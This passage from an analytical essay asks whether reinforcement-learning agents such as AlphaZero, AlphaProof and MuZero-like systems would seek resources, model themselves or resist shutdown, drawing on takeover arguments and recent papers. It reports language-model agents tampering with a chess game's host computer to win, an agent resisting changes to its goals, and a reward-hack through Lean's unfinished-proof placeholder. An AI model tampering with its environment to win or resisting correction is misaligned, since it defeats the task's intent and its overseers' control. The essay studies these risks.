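It is hard to notice when a task lacks such limits. Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that even a narrow goal could lead to an enormous subgoal. In Minsky's example, a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal is narrow in subject, but "best possible" puts no limit on time or equipment. Asking the machine to play as well as possible in three hours on one computer does limit both, as long as the designers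 penalize the right things. A penalty for renting computers would not deter a program from breaking into others.

Drexler's alternative to a single powerful agent is a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Developing a new service is itself a bounded task, so the collection could become able to do almost anything. He acknowledges that reinforcement learning can be unsafe, and gives the example of a system with full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall.

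Drexler therefore agrees that a strong optimizer could be dangerous in an open environment with an open-ended objective. He disagrees with Omohundro mainly about how often anyone needs to build one. Drexler thinks practical tasks nearly always have limits, since customers want results soon and at a reasonable cost.

### A wider domain in a closed environment

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, shows what can happen when little besides the domain changes. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero. The agent works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

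The state is Lean's display of the facts established so far in a proof and the goals that remain. An action is a tactic, a short text command for advancing the proof. An episode starts with a new statement and ends when the agent finds a proof or runs out of time. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the agent does best by finding a short proof. AlphaProof chooses tactics with a network and a tree search, much as AlphaZero chooses moves.

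Proofs often split into parts, and the agent has to complete all of them. Suppose one part needs three more tactics and another needs five, with a reward of −1 for each tactic. Hubert and colleagues use the worse of the two values, −5, rather than their sum, −8. The objective therefore favours proofs whose longest branch is short.

AlphaZero learned only from its own games, whereas AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. In the main stage of training, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together, AlphaProof and a separate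 geometry program reached the score of a silver medallist, though the computation took days.

AlphaProof searches a far more varied space than a chess program does, and its actions are pieces of text rather than moves from a fixed list. But Lean still determines what every action does. A tactic can change only the state of a proof, and the score depends only on the current problem. AlphaProof could become much better at mathematics and still have no action that affects whether it keeps running.

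AlphaProof's boundaries are looser than AlphaZero's. Drexler argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from whatever it does. By this argument, AlphaZero can't know about computers, because its network only ever received board positions. The argument offers less assurance about AlphaProof, whose network was trained on a great deal of code, even if its input during a proof is only the state of that proof.

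AlphaProof's weights can also change while it works on a problem, unlike AlphaZero's during a match. For the hardest problems, a separate program generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before trying the original again. But people designed this process, and no tactic lets the agent start it, stop it or choose its objective.

A closed environment also depends on a reliable judge. Lean has a placeholder that marks a proof as unfinished. If the environment mistakenly accepted the placeholder as a complete proof, AlphaProof could finish every problem in one step for a score of −1, and training would teach it to do so. The agent would be useless for proving theorems, but it would be no more able to affect the outside world than before.

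### What a wide range of goals requires

AlphaZero and AlphaProof each have one kind of goal, while a general assistant has to pursue whatever goal its user gives it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of long tasks without learning how its environment works.

Their environment consists of states, actions and a probability P for each possible next state after each action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a charger and then a door, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent doesn't need to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate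 each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. An agent that handles longer tasks must have learned a more accurate model.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. We tell it that it succeeds if it presses a left-hand button and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or if it presses a right-hand button and the door then opens more than k times. If k is 50, a competent robot presses the right-hand button, and if k is 90, it presses the left. Its choice changes when k is close to 70, so we can estimate the probability without looking inside the robot.

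Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't observe everything. Agents that act partly at random must still learn about their environment, though the model recovered from them is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

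The result does not extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action, which need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts perfectly whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

This helps explain why the boundaries of a closed game may not hold for general tasks. An agent that can carry out long tasks in an office must encode a lot about how the office responds to it. If the tasks involve money, people and computers, its model starts to cover what Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires. However, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains this information. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

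### Whether the theorem extends to a self-model

The theorem does not show that a general agent needs a model of itself. The probabilities it recovers describe how the environment responds to actions, not how the agent chooses them. AlphaZero's search likewise uses a model of the game that does not include the agent.

We could try to include the agent in the environment by making its computer part of the states. Suppose a warehouse robot runs on a computer in a back room, and some of its tasks involve that room. To do them well, the robot must learn which actions would turn the computer off. It then has accurate information about its own computer, but the theorem doesn't require it to represent the computer as its own.

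The theorem also doesn't cover permanent shutdown, the event that matters most in Omohundro's robot example. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions, but an agent switched off for good can't turn itself back on.

### Agents that predict themselves

Other people and programs give an agent a stronger reason to model itself. If they act on predictions of the agent, it can predict them better by knowing what they expect it to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that do this. Most of the team works at Google, and it includes Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

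Unlike AIXI, the agents in the new theory consider many possible universes that each contain both the agent and its environment. They predict their own actions along with everything else. When such an agent observes its own action, it learns about itself and may also learn about similar agents.

Suppose an agent plays against its twin. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the twin's choice as fixed should defect, since defecting earns more whatever the twin does. But if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's, and the two choices match with probability q, then cooperating earns 3q points on average and defecting earns 5 − 4q. The agent should then cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

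AlphaZero also faces a copy of itself in self-play, but it has nothing to gain from this kind of reasoning, because in chess one player's gain is the other's loss. The kind of self-model that Meulemans and colleagues describe becomes useful when agents can do better by working together.

A practical version of their agent closely resembles MuZero, since it learns a model and uses it to look a few steps ahead, but its model can also predict changes in the agent itself, including what the agent will learn. If its operators planned to swap its network for a weaker one, such an agent could predict that it would soon play badly and choose a simpler position, which AlphaZero's search cannot do.

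An agent that predicts a change to a weaker network can adapt its play, but it can resist the change only if one of its actions affects whether the change happens. It has reason to resist only if the change would lead to results it values less. Meulemans and colleagues study cooperation and prediction, not shutdown.

Self-prediction can also make an agent worse at learning. The agent may come to believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it is in a low-reward universe. It then never departs from that behaviour, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

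Nobody can build the ideal agents that the full theory describes, but many current language models, like those agents, model observations and actions together, because they learn to predict sequences that contain both. Meulemans and colleagues stress that these models learn very differently from the ideal agents, and that training networks to anticipate a changing future as reliably as those agents do is still an open problem.

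### Longer episodes

Giving a program like AlphaZero a longer-term objective would change little if everything else stayed the same. If it had to win as many games as possible over a year, its best strategy would still be to play each game as well as possible, because every game starts from the same position and nothing in one game affects the next.

This changes when something carries over from one game to the next. Suppose the program has an hour of thinking time for a match of two games, and using 30 minutes on each gives it an even chance of winning each one. Using 40 minutes on the first game raises its chance there to 60% but lowers its chance in the second to 35%. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning the current game uses the 40 minutes, while one that maximizes expected wins across the match uses 30, because that gives it 1 expected win instead of 0.95. Thinking time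 is now a resource worth saving, though only in a harmless sense.

Some of the people behind reinforcement learning want agents with much longer horizons. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who was first author on the AlphaZero papers, argues that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that act in the world over long periods instead of in short, separate episodes, and that learn from rewards based on what happens there. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

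Silver and Sutton suggest that people's reactions could help correct a badly chosen reward as the agent learns. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that their proposal leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. Later corrections could also fail if the agent resisted changes to its goals, as the "realistic" agents described by Everitt and colleagues do.

An agent given a long task doesn't necessarily acquire a lasting goal of its own. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions two well-known arguments for catastrophe, distinguishes being goal-directed from having fixed preferences about the world. Its example is a rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever. If we put the rat six steps away and it walks six, we can predict its behaviour better by assuming that it is trying to reach the lever. The rat behaves consistently and adapts to obstacles without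 needing a plan for the rest of its life.

According to the essay, the arguments for takeover also require that an AI's preferences concern what happens after the current episode and stay much the same from one context to another. AlphaZero meets only the second requirement, because it tries to win every game it plays but places no value on anything afterwards. A language model might meet only the first. If asked to make sure that someone gets to a meeting next Thursday, it would aim at an outcome days away, but it might have a completely different aim in its next conversation.

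The essay also considers a reply that it attributes, with some reconstruction, to Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to this reply, a system that reliably does useful work must have a stable way of choosing between plans, so it will behave as if it had one utility function. The essay answers that a stable rule, such as carrying out the user's request, can produce different goals in different contexts. Even if someone can later find a utility function that fits the system's behaviour, that function need not have produced the behaviour.

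This answer weakens the argument that an AI would scheme across many conversations. It is less reassuring about a single long task, because staying switched on for several days would help an agent pursuing a goal for next Thursday. So the length of the task matters even if the agent's goals vary from one task to another.

### More actions

Giving an agent extra actions could produce a simple form of resource-seeking without changing its objective. Suppose MuZero plays chess through an interface with an additional button that takes computing power from another program. With the extra power, it wins 65% of its games instead of 60% and loses the rest. MuZero would sometimes press the button while exploring, and because it would win more of those games, training would favour pressing it, even if MuZero had no representation of computing power.

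The agent would have learned about only this button, just as the grid agents learned to avoid only one kind of interruption. To find a new way to take computing power, an agent needs either a lot of varied practice or a world model that covers computers.

Language models have at least a partial model of the computer a game runs on, because they learn from text about computers. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told language-model agents to win against a strong chess engine. The agents could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so they could tamper with the game as well as play moves. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, often tried to tamper without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

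The chess agents had nearly the same aim as AlphaZero but could take a much wider range of actions. They also differ from AlphaZero in too many other ways for us to conclude that only its restriction to board moves stops it from doing the same.

| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | Language-model chess agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learned from | Its own games | Code, mathematics and its own proofs | Large amounts of human text, then further training |
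| What it can do | Play legal moves | Apply steps in a proof | Run commands on a computer |
| Where its aim comes from | A score in its search | A reward for short proofs | An instruction in words |
| When the task ends | At the end of the game | At a proof or a time limit | At the end of the run |
| Success by normal means | Usual | Frequent | Very unlikely against a strong engine |

### What these comparisons cannot isolate

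Several of these differences could explain the tampering by themselves. The language models had learned about computer files from their training text. They also had little chance of winning by normal play, whereas AlphaZero would usually gain little by cheating. Training has often rewarded reasoning models for completing tasks by any method that passes a test. And an instruction to win, unlike a score for the final position, leaves the agent to decide what counts as winning.

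A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Researchers could give the same language model the same instruction but accept only legal moves, which would show how much the extra actions matter. They could also let the model keep its full set of commands but play a weak opponent. If the tampering stopped, that would suggest the model tampers mainly when it can't win otherwise, as Carlsmith's account of incentives would predict. Finally, they could train a MuZero-like program on an interface with extra commands, to see how much an optimizer finds without knowledge from human text.

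Behaviour alone might not reveal what an agent is trying to do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on grids where it had to reach a goal square. It chose worse moves on grids that were larger or had more walls. A model that fails to reach the square may therefore have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

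Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it wasn't just following habits tied to one layout. But in grids with a key and no door, where the key had no use, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Getting the key may have been one of the model's goals, or the model may have wrongly predicted that it would need the key.

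To help separate explanations like these, Arghal and colleagues also used probes to read where the model represented itself and the goal on the grid. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. If an agent walks the wrong way on the real grid but the right way on its own map, its belief is wrong rather than its goal. A similar test of a chess agent that tampers with the game would need to show whether the agent represents tampering as a permitted way to win or as a breach of the rules that it commits anyway.
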